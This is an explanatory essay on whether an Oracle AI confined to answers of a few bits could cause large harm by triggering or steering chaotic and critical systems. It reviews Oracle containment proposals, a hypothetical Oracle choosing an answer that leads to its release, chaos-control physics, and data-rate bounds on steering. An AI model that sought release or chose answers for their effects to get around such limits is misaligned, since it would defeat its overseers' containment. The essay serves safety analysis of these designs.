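# Can small, well-timed inputs let a narrow-output AI steer large systems?

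## The argument for limiting an AI's output, and the objection from sensitive systems

In AI safety research, an Oracle is an AI that only answers questions, so it can affect the world only through the answers people read. In *Thinking inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this design as a way to use a system that might be far more intelligent than its makers and might have flawed goals. They found that even an AI this restricted presents considerable challenges. A stricter version also limits how much the Oracle can say, for example to one answer from a short list. A narrow-output AI is any AI that can affect the world only through a small number of bits.

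The argument for limiting an AI's output is that most harmful plans require more communication than a short answer allows. The objection from physics is that some systems, such as the atmosphere, amplify tiny disturbances into large changes, and others are so close to a threshold that one small event can make the whole system collapse. If such systems are common, a few well-chosen bits might do great harm.

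### The low-bandwidth Oracle

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as a coin toss. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. An answer chosen from a list of N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits, so a list of 1,024 answers allows at most ten bits. Bandwidth is the number of bits an AI can send, per answer or per unit of time.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) states the argument most clearly. It assumes a worst case in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward if people release it from confinement, and has at least one possible output, called e, that would eventually lead to its release. The Oracle then makes a one-step choice between e and the ordinary outputs o₁ to oₙ. Since e earns the most, an Oracle that maximises reward gives e, whatever the question was. The argument holds however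 e works, as long as the Oracle can give it.

The designers of a low-bandwidth Oracle make e unavailable by leaving it off a list L of allowed answers. The Oracle would still earn more from e than from anything on the list, but it has no way to send it. The design is attractive because its safety depends on the list rather than on the Oracle's goals, so nobody has to discover or correct those goals. In the extreme case, the Oracle answers a single question with yes or no, and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would lead to its release. For more general answers, they suggest that the designers estimate K, the length of the shortest harmful message, and allow only messages shorter than K. If K is eleven bits, the Oracle may send up to ten.

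One condition is that the Oracle's reward must depend only on the current answer, because answers that are safe individually may be dangerous in combination.

A list of answers does not make a question, so the designers also need a reward that tells the Oracle what they want. Suppose L is a list of companies and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer the reward

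R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank that the chosen company turns out to have. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. With 500 companies the answer carries about nine bits.

Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a public call for good questions to put to Oracles, contains a larger example. A funder has a million research projects to choose from and asks the Oracle to name one. The funder pays for that project and another picked at random, compares them after a year, and rewards the Oracle if its choice did better. The answer is only about twenty bits long, yet it could be worth a great deal. Armstrong acknowledges that with this approach people cannot ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify a question.

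The funding example also shows why the number of bits is an awkward measure of what an answer can do. Those twenty bits are valuable because of the knowledge used to choose them, and limiting the output does not reduce that knowledge. If that knowledge lets a short answer do a lot of good, it might also let one do a lot of harm.

The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of K. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that designers who are unsure of the safe length may have to settle for a much smaller list than they would like. The natural way to estimate K is to ask how much text it takes to talk a person into something or describe a weapon, which leaves out any effect that doesn't depend on the content of the answer. By this estimate, a one-word answer is about as safe as an answer can be. But if hearing "yes" rather than "no" could tip some large system one way or the other, K might be a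 single bit, and then no useful list would pass.

### Where the idea stands now

AI development has moved away from limited output. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the leading companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents, which plan and act on their own across most tasks. In late 2026, the leading models work as agents and have very wide output. The low-bandwidth argument therefore concerns systems that someone deliberately restricts, either by building them with narrow output or by placing a capable model behind a narrow channel.

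*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes AI that only answers questions as a recurring idea in AI safety, and warns that once somebody acts on an answer, it becomes one of the causes of what it describes. The most developed recent version is the "Scientist AI", which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 and likened to earlier work on Oracles. It combines a world model, which generates theories that would explain the observed data, with an inference machine, which takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct.

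Their safety argument divides agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances. They hold that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the ways that worry them most, so taking away any one would remove most of the risk of losing control. As a precaution, they restrict two, giving the Scientist AI no goals and limiting its "actions" to calculating probabilities.

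A later version of the argument focuses mostly on the AI's goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) contrast their approach with earlier Oracle research, which tried to contain a finished superintelligence. They want to train a predictor that is very unlikely to form preferences at all. The training data record most ordinary text as "someone claimed X" rather than "X", so that the predictor treats human goals as evidence to explain rather than something to imitate. Training is also "consequence-invariant", meaning that it uses a fixed set of data and never favours one candidate predictor over another because of what its answers would cause. A guardrail outside the predictor withholds any answer that would raise the predicted probability of harm too far above what it would be if the predictor gave no answer.

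From this they derive a bound:

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among predictors with a similar training loss, and C measures how much training can raise that share. The argument is that R is tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and that C is small, because training does not reward effects on the world.

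This design does not cap the number of bits. The predictor can answer any number of questions and attach its reasoning, so it is related to the low-bandwidth Oracle but is not an example of one. The objection from sensitive systems still applies to the design's assumption about coordination. Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, likewise listed one-off honest mistakes among the things the argument does not cover. The proof would therefore not cover a disaster that one wrong answer could set off. However, deliberate steering requires choosing answers for their effects, and a predictor without goals has no reason to do that.

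### The objection

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) opens with the objection in its most extreme form. People keep an AI in a box and talk to it. The AI says something that leads its listener to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a sequence of events that no human could follow, ending in factories with the power to kill everyone. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls this kind of story ridiculous. It argues that some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic, and that no intelligence could have foreseen what came after it.

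A chaotic system is deterministic, so two copies that start in exactly the same state stay identical, but small differences between copies grow exponentially. The weather is the usual example. According to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), after about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from historical records for the same place.

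The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which the differences grow. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a figure for pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Since log₂ 5 is about 2.3, the exponent is about 2.3 bits per bounce. A player who knows the position to one part in a thousand has about ten bits of information, and loses them after little more than four bounces. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds another ten bits, enough to predict only about four more bounces. This is why AI Impacts regards chaos as a ceiling on intelligence. Cleverness and better instruments do help, but predicting each additional bounce requires about five times more precision.

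The arithmetic gives the boxed AI in the story poor odds of success. It would have to know, when it speaks, how every later link in the chain will turn out, including what the weather, the traffic and many human brains will be doing months ahead.

Other writers draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same mathematics. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post says another name for chaotic systems is "steerable systems". If small differences grow into large ones, someone who knows the present state and the laws of motion can choose a small push now to get a large change later. Gwern Branwen, in a dispute over *You can't predict a game of pinball*, similarly called prediction and control duals. The reply in the comments is that anyone who cannot predict a system in practice does not know its state or laws well enough to steer it either. Another commenter says steering is possible, but only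 "with ongoing intervention", because the system departs from the intended course once the controller loses contact.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are considering different cases. AI Impacts argues against steering with a single input followed by a long wait, and its argument seems right. The defenders of steering have in mind inputs that somebody renews as the errors grow. AI Impacts grants that this can work for weather, noting that cloud seeding gives people partial control but that they would have to adjust what they do every day. Engineers call this feedback control, which means observing a system repeatedly and choosing each input based on what one has observed. Open-loop control means applying inputs fixed in advance. The boxed AI's remark is open-loop control with one input, which is about the least favourable way to steer a chaotic system. An Oracle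 that answers a question every morning is in a different position, because it can learn something from the questions about how the world has changed since the day before.

The LessWrong post on chaos and superintelligence gives another example of control, in which rapid vibration holds a double pendulum upright without anyone having to observe it. The vibration has to be vigorous and continuous, though. The example therefore shows that people can control a chaotic system, but it doesn't show that a small input is enough.

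There is also a more practical answer to AI Impacts. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can still control it, rather than forecasting ten bounces ahead. Likewise, an AI that chose its answers to do harm would have no reason to rely on a long chain of unpredictable links. It would look for a short chain, or for a system that would produce most of the harm by itself. Two kinds of system fit that description.

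In the simpler case, the system has more than one attractor. An attractor is a set of states that a system moves toward by itself and then stays in, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. If two bowls stand side by side, a single push that sends the marble over the rim between them has a lasting effect. Attractors also limit what a small disturbance can do. The weather never repeats itself exactly, but it stays within the range that makes up the climate, so a small disturbance might move a London storm from Tuesday to Thursday but could not give London a frozen July.

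A critical system is one at a threshold, where a small event can set off a cascade of any size. A cascade is a chain of events in which each failure, sale or adoption causes more of the same. On a mountainside loaded with snow, for example, the same turn by the same skier may loosen a handful of snow or the whole slope. To set off a cascade, the AI would need to know that the system is at its threshold and have an answer on its list that could trigger one, but it would not need a long forecast.

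### Amplitude and bandwidth, triggering and steering

An input can be small in two largely independent ways. It can have low amplitude, meaning little energy, money or force, or low bandwidth, meaning few bits. A whispered conversation carries thousands of bits with almost no amplitude, while an order to open a dam or keep it shut carries one bit and can release an enormous weight of water. Restricting an AI to a list of answers or a maximum length limits only the bits. Whoever acts on the answer supplies the amplitude, so a government that asks an Oracle whether to open the dam can turn a one-bit answer into a large physical effect.

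Much of the objection's intuitive force comes from confusing the amplitude of an input with the number of bits needed to select it. Chaos reduces the amplitude needed, in principle to almost nothing, but it does not follow that chaos also reduces the number of bits. An AI that can answer only yes or no selects between at most two futures, however different they are, and somebody else determines what those futures are by choosing the question and deciding what to do with each answer. The answer is still one bit long even if working out which one is better takes an exact model of the atmosphere.

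The effect of the AI's input also varies. It may trigger an event, which means setting it off without choosing the details, or steer a system, which means bringing it to a chosen outcome or holding it there. A skier who sets off an avalanche triggers it but has no control over which trees are left standing. Keeping one valley dry on the day of a festival would be steering, and would require a forecast, a series of adjustments and some way of checking whether they were working.

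Steering is more impressive than triggering, and the story of the boxed AI is about steering because every link has to turn out as planned. But triggering may be enough to cause harm. Getting a particular share price on a particular day requires steering, whereas someone who wants a panic and does not mind which banks fail only has to find a market that is ready for one.

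## How small inputs steer a chaotic system

Since 1990, physicists have known how to hold a chaotic system on a chosen course with inputs that are very small compared with the motion they control. They have done it with a magnetic ribbon, lasers, electronic circuits and a chemical reaction, often by changing one setting by a few per cent. Spacecraft navigators have used the same sensitivity to small inputs to send a probe to a comet it could not have reached on its fuel alone. The objection from sensitive systems has a sound basis in physics, but these cases also show that a controller needs much more than a small input.

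### Holding a system on an unstable orbit

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) introduced the standard method, which physicists call the OGY method after its inventors' initials. A chaotic attractor contains infinitely many periodic orbits, which are paths the system would repeat forever if it followed one exactly. All of them are unstable, so a system that is slightly off one soon leaves it, wanders, and later passes close to another. The OGY method picks one orbit and keeps the system on it. Because the orbit is already one of the system's own motions, the controller only has to cancel the drift away from it while that drift is still small.

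The controller first observes the system without acting on it. It measures one quantity, such as the position of a moving part, and treats several successive readings together as a description of the system's state, so nobody needs to know the system's equations. It then keeps one state per cycle, which turns a continuous motion into a list of points. An orbit that repeats every cycle appears on this list as a fixed point, a state that leads back to itself. An orbit that repeats every two cycles appears as two alternating points.

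Next, the controller chooses the orbit that gives the best performance and examines the states around it. Near a fixed point in two dimensions, the system moves toward the point along a stable direction and away from it along an unstable direction. Each cycle multiplies the distance along the unstable direction by a factor λ, called the unstable multiplier. The controller must also determine how far the fixed point moves when a setting p, such as a voltage, changes slightly.

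Then the controller waits. A chaotic system eventually passes close to every point on its attractor, so it will come near the chosen one without help. When it does, the controller changes p for one cycle by

Δp = (λ / (λ − 1)) × (d / g),

where d is the system's distance from the fixed point along the unstable direction, and g is how far the fixed point moves in that direction per unit of p. This change puts the next state on the stable direction, and from there the system approaches the fixed point by itself. In a real system, noise and small errors push it off again, so the controller measures d and recalculates Δp at every cycle. If the formula calls for a bigger change than the controller is able to make, p stays at its normal value and the wait continues.

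In the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1993), Mark Spano and William Ditto, physicists who used the method in the laboratory, compare it to balancing a baseball on a saddle. The ball settles by itself from front to back but tends to roll off at the sides. If someone shifts the saddle a little, so that the ball is on the other side of the ridge, the ball rolls back toward where the ridge used to be. The saddle's shape causes most of the ball's motion, and the person only has to keep shifting the saddle in time.

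Ott and colleagues regard chaos as an advantage for control. If a system's natural motion is periodic, a small change of setting alters that motion only slightly, so getting a very different motion requires a large change. A chaotic system has many possible orbits, and the controller can switch between them without rebuilding the system, but it can only choose orbits that the attractor already contains.

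### The logistic map at r = 3.9

The logistic map is a simple system in which to see the numbers. It is the rule

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ),

where x lies between 0 and 1 and r is a setting. It can stand for an animal population, with x as its size relative to some maximum and r as its growth rate. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, work through the OGY method for this map at r = 3.8. The same steps apply at r = 3.9, where the map is also chaotic.

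The fixed point is the value that the rule leaves unchanged, x* = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744. The slope of the map there is 2 − r = −1.9, so each step carries a nearby state to the opposite side of the fixed point and almost doubles its distance. Changing r by a small amount Δr moves the next value by x*(1 − x*)Δr, or about 0.19066Δr. If x is now a distance d above the fixed point, its next distance is therefore about

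−1.9d + 0.19066Δr.

Setting this to zero gives Δr ≈ 9.97d, which agrees with the general formula. The map is one-dimensional, so there is no stable direction to aim for, and the correction puts x directly on the fixed point.

Suppose x is 0.7442, which is 0.00061 above the fixed point. Without control, it would be 0.00116 below the fixed point after one step and roughly 0.1 away after eight. If the controller raises r to 3.90608 for one step, the next value is within 0.000004 of the fixed point. The remaining error comes from the map's curvature, which the straight-line calculation leaves out.

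The correction does not have to be exact. The distance from the fixed point still shrinks at every step if the controller multiplies d by anything between about 4.7 and 15.2. A correction with the right sign but a size wrong by 40 per cent would still work, only more slowly. In an article for the Office of Naval Research, Spano and Ditto suggest a shortcut that relies on this tolerance. The experimenter locates the fixed point, guesses the multiplier and adjusts it until the control works.

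How close the system has to be is a much stricter matter. If r may change by at most 0.01, the largest distance that the controller can correct is 0.01/9.97, or about 0.001. Control works only while x is between about 0.7426 and 0.7446, and the rest of the time the controller can do nothing except wait. For a one-dimensional map, Boccaletti and colleagues give the average wait as about

1 / (2ερ),

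where ε is the largest correctable distance and ρ is the density of the system's visits near the target. If the visits were spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ would be 1 and the average wait would be about 500 steps. The real visits are uneven, so this is only a rough figure. The way it changes is more dependable. A limit of 0.001 on the change in r makes the wait ten times longer, about 5,000 steps, and a limit of 0.1 makes it ten times shorter. With no limit at all the problem disappears, because lowering r to 2 ends the chaos immediately.

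Whether 500 steps is a long time depends on the system. Earle Hunt of Ohio University controlled an electronic circuit that oscillated 53,000 times a second, so 500 cycles would take about a hundredth of a second. For a population that breeds once a year, 500 steps would take five centuries. An attacker using this method could make the input almost as small as they liked, but the smaller the input, the longer they would have to wait before they could act.

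### Longer waits and the effect of noise

Ott and colleagues tested their predictions on the Hénon map, a two-dimensional rule that researchers often use to study chaos:

xₙ₊₁ = A − xₙ² + 0.3yₙ, yₙ₊₁ = xₙ.

A is the setting that the controller may change, and its normal value is 1.4. They took 128 random starting points and ran the map without control until the points had spread over the attractor. They then switched on the control and counted the steps until each point came very close to the fixed point. They repeated this for many values of p*, the largest permitted change in A.

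Their theory predicts that the average wait is proportional to 1/p* raised to the power

γ = 1 + ln|λᵤ| / (2 ln(1/|λₛ|)),

where λᵤ and λₛ are the multipliers along the unstable and stable directions. At these settings γ comes to about 1.18, so cutting the permitted change tenfold makes the average wait about fifteen times longer, compared with ten times for the logistic map. The wait is more sensitive in two dimensions because the system has to be close to the fixed point in both directions. If it is within reach along the unstable direction but too far off along the stable one, the curvature of the map spoils the correction, and the system escapes and wanders off again. The simulated waits followed the predicted trend well, with irregularities that Ott and colleagues put down to the fractal structure of the attractor.

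The waits also vary widely. They follow an exponential distribution, so about one in twenty is more than three times as long as the average, and having already waited a long time doesn't shorten the expected remaining wait. A controller using this method can therefore choose what the system will do but has little control over when it starts.

Noise sets a lower limit on the size of the inputs. If the random disturbance at each step is always smaller than the largest distance the controller can correct, the system stays under control indefinitely. In the logistic example, that limit is about 0.001. A larger disturbance pushes the system out of the controller's range, and the controller must wait about another 500 steps for it to return. Measurement errors do similar damage, because a controller that misjudges x applies the wrong correction and leaves the next state off target by 1.9 times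 the error. Reducing the permitted input therefore lengthens the wait and makes the control more fragile.

Ott and colleagues added unbounded random noise to the Hénon map at two strengths. Over 1,500 steps, the system spent most of its time near the fixed point, with occasional bursts of chaos that were less frequent when the noise was weaker. They allowed A to change by up to 0.2 from its normal value of 1.29, or about 15 per cent. The method can therefore work despite some noise, but the inputs in this test were not especially small.

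### Control in the laboratory

The first experiment to control chaos used an upright ribbon of magnetic material about 100 millimetres long, 3 wide and 0.025 thick. In a weak magnetic field the ribbon becomes about ten times less stiff and buckles under its own weight, and in a stronger field it stiffens and stands up again. A field that alternates between the two makes the ribbon sway, and the swaying becomes chaotic if the alternating field is strong enough. The experimenters measured the ribbon's position once per cycle with a beam of light, and a computer made small changes to the steady part of the field.

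According to Spano and Ditto's account for the Office of Naval Research, the computer switched the ribbon from chaos to a motion that repeated every four cycles, then every one, two, one and four again. Between these periods of control, the ribbon moved chaotically while the computer waited for it to approach the next orbit. They also found a partial exception to the rule that the controller can choose only from the attractor's own orbits. Once the computer controlled the ribbon, the experimenters could slowly change the temperature until the attractor no longer included the controlled state, and the control still held, keeping the ribbon in a state it would never have reached by itself.

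A biological experiment was less successful. Spano, Ditto and their collaborators used a drug to make a piece of rabbit heart beat chaotically, predicted when each beat would come, and triggered some beats early with an electrical stimulus. Although they had a direct connection to the tissue and measured every beat, they could not get a good normal rhythm, which a doctor would have chosen. They did consistently get a rhythm that repeated every three beats, which they thought would pump blood better than chaotic beating.

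### Targeting

The OGY method can take a long time because it waits for the system's chaotic motion to bring it within reach. Targeting shortens the wait by making a small change early and letting the system amplify it into a large one that ends at the target. *Controlling Chaos, Targeting, and Transport* (Bollt, 1995) illustrates this with the logistic map at r = 3.9, starting at x = 0.4 and aiming for 0.8. The controller may change r once, to any value between 3.8 and 4.0, and must then restore it to 3.9.

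After one step, x can be anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.96, depending on the choice of r. After two steps the range is 0.15 to 0.31, and after three it is 0.50 to 0.84. The last range includes 0.8, which x reaches if the controller sets r to about 3.832. If the controller had left r alone, x would have been about 0.70 after three steps.

The same reasoning can shorten the 500-step wait described earlier. Suppose x is 0.4, the limit on the change in r is again 0.01, and the target is the fixed point at 0.744. Setting r to about 3.8943 for one step and then restoring it to 3.9 brings x to the fixed point after eight steps. To arrive within 0.001 of the fixed point, where the OGY method can take over, the controller has to set r to within about 0.00003 of the correct value and measure the starting x to within about 0.00001. It needs this precision because the system amplifies errors in r and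 x just as it amplifies the deliberate change in r.

A controller that can keep intervening needs less precision, because it can measure the system again after each step and calculate a new nudge. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) found a simple targeting procedure for approximately one-dimensional systems and showed that it works even with noise.

The first laboratory demonstration followed in the same year. In *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) reported that they could quickly direct a chaotic system, a magnetic ribbon like the one in the earlier control experiment, from an arbitrary starting state to any state accessible to it. As Bollt describes it, they built a one-dimensional model from recorded measurements and recalculated the nudge as they went. Reaching the target typically took 500 cycles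 without targeting and an average of 20 with it. The reduction can be far greater in theoretical work. *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) describes a case in which a typical wait of 10¹⁰ time units fell to about 10.

Targeting becomes much harder as the number of dimensions increases. In one dimension, the possible results of a nudge form a line that soon covers the whole range, including the target. In two dimensions, the line has to pass close to a target on a surface, which may take a long time. Bollt also points out that the search grows quickly. Covering a d-dimensional space with regions of radius ε takes roughly ε⁻ᵈ of them, so at a radius of 0.01 a line needs about a hundred and a four-dimensional space about a hundred million. He estimated that even in a two-dimensional example, finding a particular 131-step route by trying every possible nudge would have required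 about ten billion trial points.

One way round this is to study the system beforehand and store a library of short paths to the target, together with paths that lead to those paths. The controller then only has to steer the system onto the nearest stored path. This makes targeting feasible in some higher-dimensional systems, but it requires a long record of the system's behaviour across most of its attractor, whereas the OGY method only requires knowledge of a small neighbourhood.

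### Spacecraft

Space travel provides the largest examples. The motion of a small body under the gravity of two large ones can be chaotic, so slightly changing a spacecraft's speed at the right moment may send it to a completely different destination. Gravity provides most of the energy, and the engines only have to make the small changes in speed that determine the route.

The spacecraft ISEE-3 was designed to study the solar wind. According to NASA's *ISEE-3/ICE*, it launched in August 1978 and went into orbit around a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, on the side facing the Sun. After it finished its main mission, the NASA scientist Robert Farquhar proposed sending it to Comet Giacobini-Zinner. Drew Ex Machina's *ICE* (2015) puts the remaining fuel at 75 per cent of the original 91 kilograms, though Bollt calls the fuel budget extremely limited. Fanelli and Morris's *ICE Encounter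 Operations* (1985) explains that the remaining fuel was not enough to reach the comet without help from another body's gravity.

The assistance came from five passes by the Moon after ISEE-3 began to leave its orbit in June 1982. The last pass, on 22 December 1983 at a height of about 120 kilometres, raised the spacecraft's speed from about 4,800 to 8,000 kilometres per hour and sent it out of the Earth-Moon system. On 11 September 1985, it passed about 7,900 kilometres from the comet's nucleus and became the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

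Navigators corrected the spacecraft's course repeatedly during its long journey. Fanelli and Morris record a major manoeuvre in June 1985, after more than two months of observations had given a better estimate of the comet's path. Two smaller adjustments followed, the last only five days before the encounter. The navigators also knew the spacecraft's position and speed precisely. *Trajectory determination support and analysis for ISEE-3 from halo orbit to escape* (1984) gives accuracies of 0.1 to 10 kilometres for position and 0.3 to 2 centimetres per second for speed.

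Bollt and Meiss (1995) calculated the whole route in *Targeting chaotic orbits to the Moon through recurrence*, which makes it easier to separate the effort of steering from the effort of travel. They simulated a spacecraft moving chaotically between Earth and Moon and found a stretch of the simulation that led from the chosen starting orbit to the Moon. This route was extremely roundabout, passing 10,710 times through the plane they used to count steps. They then looked for places where the spacecraft returned almost to an earlier position and speed. At each of these, a small push could move it from the earlier part of the route to the later part, cutting out the loop between them. Removing six loops left a route of only 58 passes.

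The shortened chaotic route takes 2.05 years and requires a total change of speed of 749.6 metres per second. The conventional route, with one burn to leave Earth orbit and another to slow down at the Moon, takes 6.61 days and requires 1,219.8 metres per second. The chaotic route requires 38 per cent less change of speed, and Bollt and Meiss calculate that the same rocket could deliver 83 per cent more payload. They suggest using this route for freight rather than passengers.

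The first burn uses 744.4 of the 749.6 metres per second. Moving into the final orbit around the Moon uses about 4.5, and the pushes that remove the loops use less than 0.7 altogether, so steering accounts for less than a thousandth of the total. Steering is useful only after something, here the first burn, has supplied enough energy to make the destination reachable.

The calculation leaves out the Sun, the other planets and the slightly oval shape of the Moon's orbit, and Bollt and Meiss expected a real mission to need a more detailed model and occasional corrections. A Japanese spacecraft, Hiten, flew a related route to the Moon after the probe meant for the task was lost. The trip took about 4.4 months and passed through the region where the gravity of Earth and Sun balance. It required a larger burn to leave Earth than the route Bollt and Meiss calculated.

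### What the successful cases have in common

All of these systems have few dimensions, or behave as if they had few. The ribbon can in principle bend in infinitely many ways, but two numbers per cycle were enough to describe its actual motion. The spacecraft calculation also reduces to two numbers. Ott and colleagues expected their method to extend to systems with more dimensions, and later researchers developed versions that do. However, in a 2000 review of the field, Boccaletti and colleagues still described controlling patterns spread out in space, such as those in turbulent fluids, as an open question.

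The controllers also had a good model. A rough local model is enough to hold a system on an orbit, as the wide range of workable multipliers in the logistic example shows, but targeting requires a model of everything the system will pass through on the way. Navigators have one because the laws of gravity are known and the planets are easy to observe. The ribbon experimenters could build theirs by recording the same ribbon for as long as they liked. Few large systems offer either advantage. In *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, Liu and Barabási (2016) say a full model requires an accurate map of the connections between the parts, a description of how the parts affect one another, and precise values for the parameters. They think at least one of these is missing for most complex systems, but that some questions about control can be answered without a complete model.

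Precise measurement and low noise were just as important. The light beam gave almost noise-free readings of the ribbon, and a spacecraft moves through nearly empty space, where little disturbs it unexpectedly. Also, nobody else was adjusting the magnetic field or firing the thrusters, whereas in a market or an electricity grid many other people are acting at the same time, and their actions are noise to the controller.

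To hold a system on an unstable orbit, a controller has to correct it at every cycle and use bits to specify the size of each correction. A single well-chosen nudge can bring the logistic map to its fixed point in eight steps, but if the map arrives 0.001 away, it will be more than 0.1 away after another eight steps without correction. Bollt and Meiss's spacecraft needs no such corrections once it reaches its final orbit around the Moon, because that orbit is stable.

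## How many bits steering requires

Making a controller's inputs smaller does not reduce the number of times it has to choose one. A controller that steers with almost no force may therefore still need to send bits steadily, and a limit on an AI's output restricts how many it can send.

In the logistic map at r = 3.9, one bit per step is enough to hold x near the fixed point for as long as the controller keeps receiving those bits. Without correction, each step multiplies x's distance from the fixed point by 1.9 and moves x to the other side. Suppose x is within a distance w of the fixed point, and the controller receives one bit indicating whether x is above or below it. If x is above, the next value would fall between the fixed point and 1.9w below it. The controller therefore raises r by about 5w, which moves the next value up by 0.95w and leaves it within 0.95w of the fixed point. If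 x is below, the controller lowers r by the same amount.

Reducing w from 0.001 to 0.00001 makes the controller's changes to r a hundred times smaller, from about 0.005 to 0.00005. The controller still needs one bit per step, because the map stretches a tiny interval by the same factor as a larger one.

### The limit on feedback control

The general reason has to do with entropy, which measures uncertainty about a system's state in bits. If a system is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states, its entropy is ten bits. If the states have unequal probabilities p(x), the entropy is

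H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Steering a system to a chosen state means reducing its entropy, since the system could have been in many states beforehand and should be in very few afterwards. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy that a controller removes with feedback, and ΔH_open is the most it could remove without observing the system (open-loop control). I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system and the controller, the number of bits that the controller's choice of action reveals about the system's state. Each bit of this information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

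The simplest case is a coin under a cup. Someone wants it to show heads and may either turn it over or leave it alone. Without looking, they cannot improve on even odds, because turning over a coin in an unknown position leaves it in an unknown position. If they look, they gain one bit and can make sure of heads. If they misread the coin one time in ten, looking gives them only about 0.53 bits, and they remove the same amount of entropy. But if they may replace the coin with one that shows heads, they don't need to look. An action that leads every starting state to the same result removes entropy without any information, and the term ΔH_open accounts for such actions.

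In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd gave a short proof that feedback can remove at most I(X;C) more uncertainty than the best open-loop control, which removes ΔH_open. Once a feedback controller has observed the system and chosen an action, it does exactly what an open-loop controller would do with that action, except that the observation has already reduced the uncertainty from H(X) to H(X|C), the entropy that remains once the controller's choice is known. No single action can remove more than ΔH_open, whatever the starting uncertainty, so on average at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open remains. Someone who does not know which action the controller chose is at least that uncertain. The total reduction is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open, which equals I(X;C) + ΔH_open by the definition of I(X;C).

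Touchette and Lloyd applied this to the OGY method on the logistic map. If every available setting of r makes the map chaotic, each one spreads nearby states apart. A controller that does not observe the system can then only choose the setting that spreads them least, so ΔH_open is negative. To keep the entropy from rising, the controller must gather at least λ bits per step, where λ is the smallest available Lyapunov exponent. Holding x within an interval of width ε requires readings accurate to about ε/2^λ.

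They checked this by simulating about 10,000 trajectories at each of four values of r between 3.595 and 3.929, where the exponents range from 0.25 to 0.79 bits per step. When the controller's readings were exact except for rounding, it confined x to an interval close to the theoretical minimum, so the OGY method uses information efficiently in that case. With random noise in the readings, the interval was considerably wider, which means the method wastes some of the information.

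The theorem is about information that a controller gathers, but the same limit applies to a narrow-output AI that knows the system's state perfectly and can communicate little of it. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (Kawan and Delvenne, 2014) considers a controller that knows the whole state but can reach the machinery only through a narrow channel. The machinery's actions can depend on the state only through the messages it receives, so they can carry no more information about the state than the messages do, and ten bits of output allow at most ten bits of feedback.

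### The data-rate theorem

The Lyapunov exponent is an average over the whole attractor, but a controller that holds a system near one point only has to deal with the stretching there. At r = 3.929, the slope at the fixed point is −1.929, which requires 0.95 bits per step rather than 0.79. The result that gives this figure is the data-rate theorem. For a system that obeys linear equations, or stays close enough to a fixed point for them to be accurate, the lowest rate at which a controller can stabilise it is

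R = Σ max(0, log₂|λᵢ|) bits per step,

where the λᵢ are the multipliers along the system's separate directions. Stable directions, whose multipliers are smaller than 1, add nothing. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, credit the earliest versions to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul, and describe how later researchers extended the theorem to noisy and nonlinear systems.

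For the logistic map at r = 3.9, the theorem gives log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93 bits per step. Over ten steps, the map stretches a small interval about 613 times. Any sequence of inputs fixed in advance can bring only about 1/613 of the starting positions back into the original interval, so the controller needs at least 613 different sequences to choose from. Nine bits can select among only 512 sequences, so the controller needs at least ten bits.

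The one-bit scheme described earlier comes very close to this limit. Without noise or curvature, and with corrections that shrink with the range of possible positions, the controller can skip one message in fourteen. Thirteen corrections reduce the range to about 51 per cent of its original width, and one uncorrected step widens it again to 98 per cent. If the controller skips one message in thirteen, the range grows by nearly 3 per cent each cycle and the system eventually escapes.

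*Control Capacity* (2017) illustrates the theorem by writing the state as a binary number. Instability shifts the digits upward at every step, and digits that were too small to matter become large enough to matter. The controller has to cancel them as they rise, so it must know what they are. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) proves that if there is noise and every message has the same number of possible values, that number must be at least the multiplier rounded down, plus one. A multiplier of 1.9 therefore requires two values, or one bit per step.

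These rates limit what a narrow-output AI can stabilise by itself. An Oracle that answers yes or no once a day cannot stabilise anything whose errors more than double between answers. The pinball mentioned earlier, whose errors grow fivefold at each bounce, would need at least 2.3 bits per bounce. The bits needed in each direction add up, so a hundred independent systems like the logistic map would need 93 bits per step.

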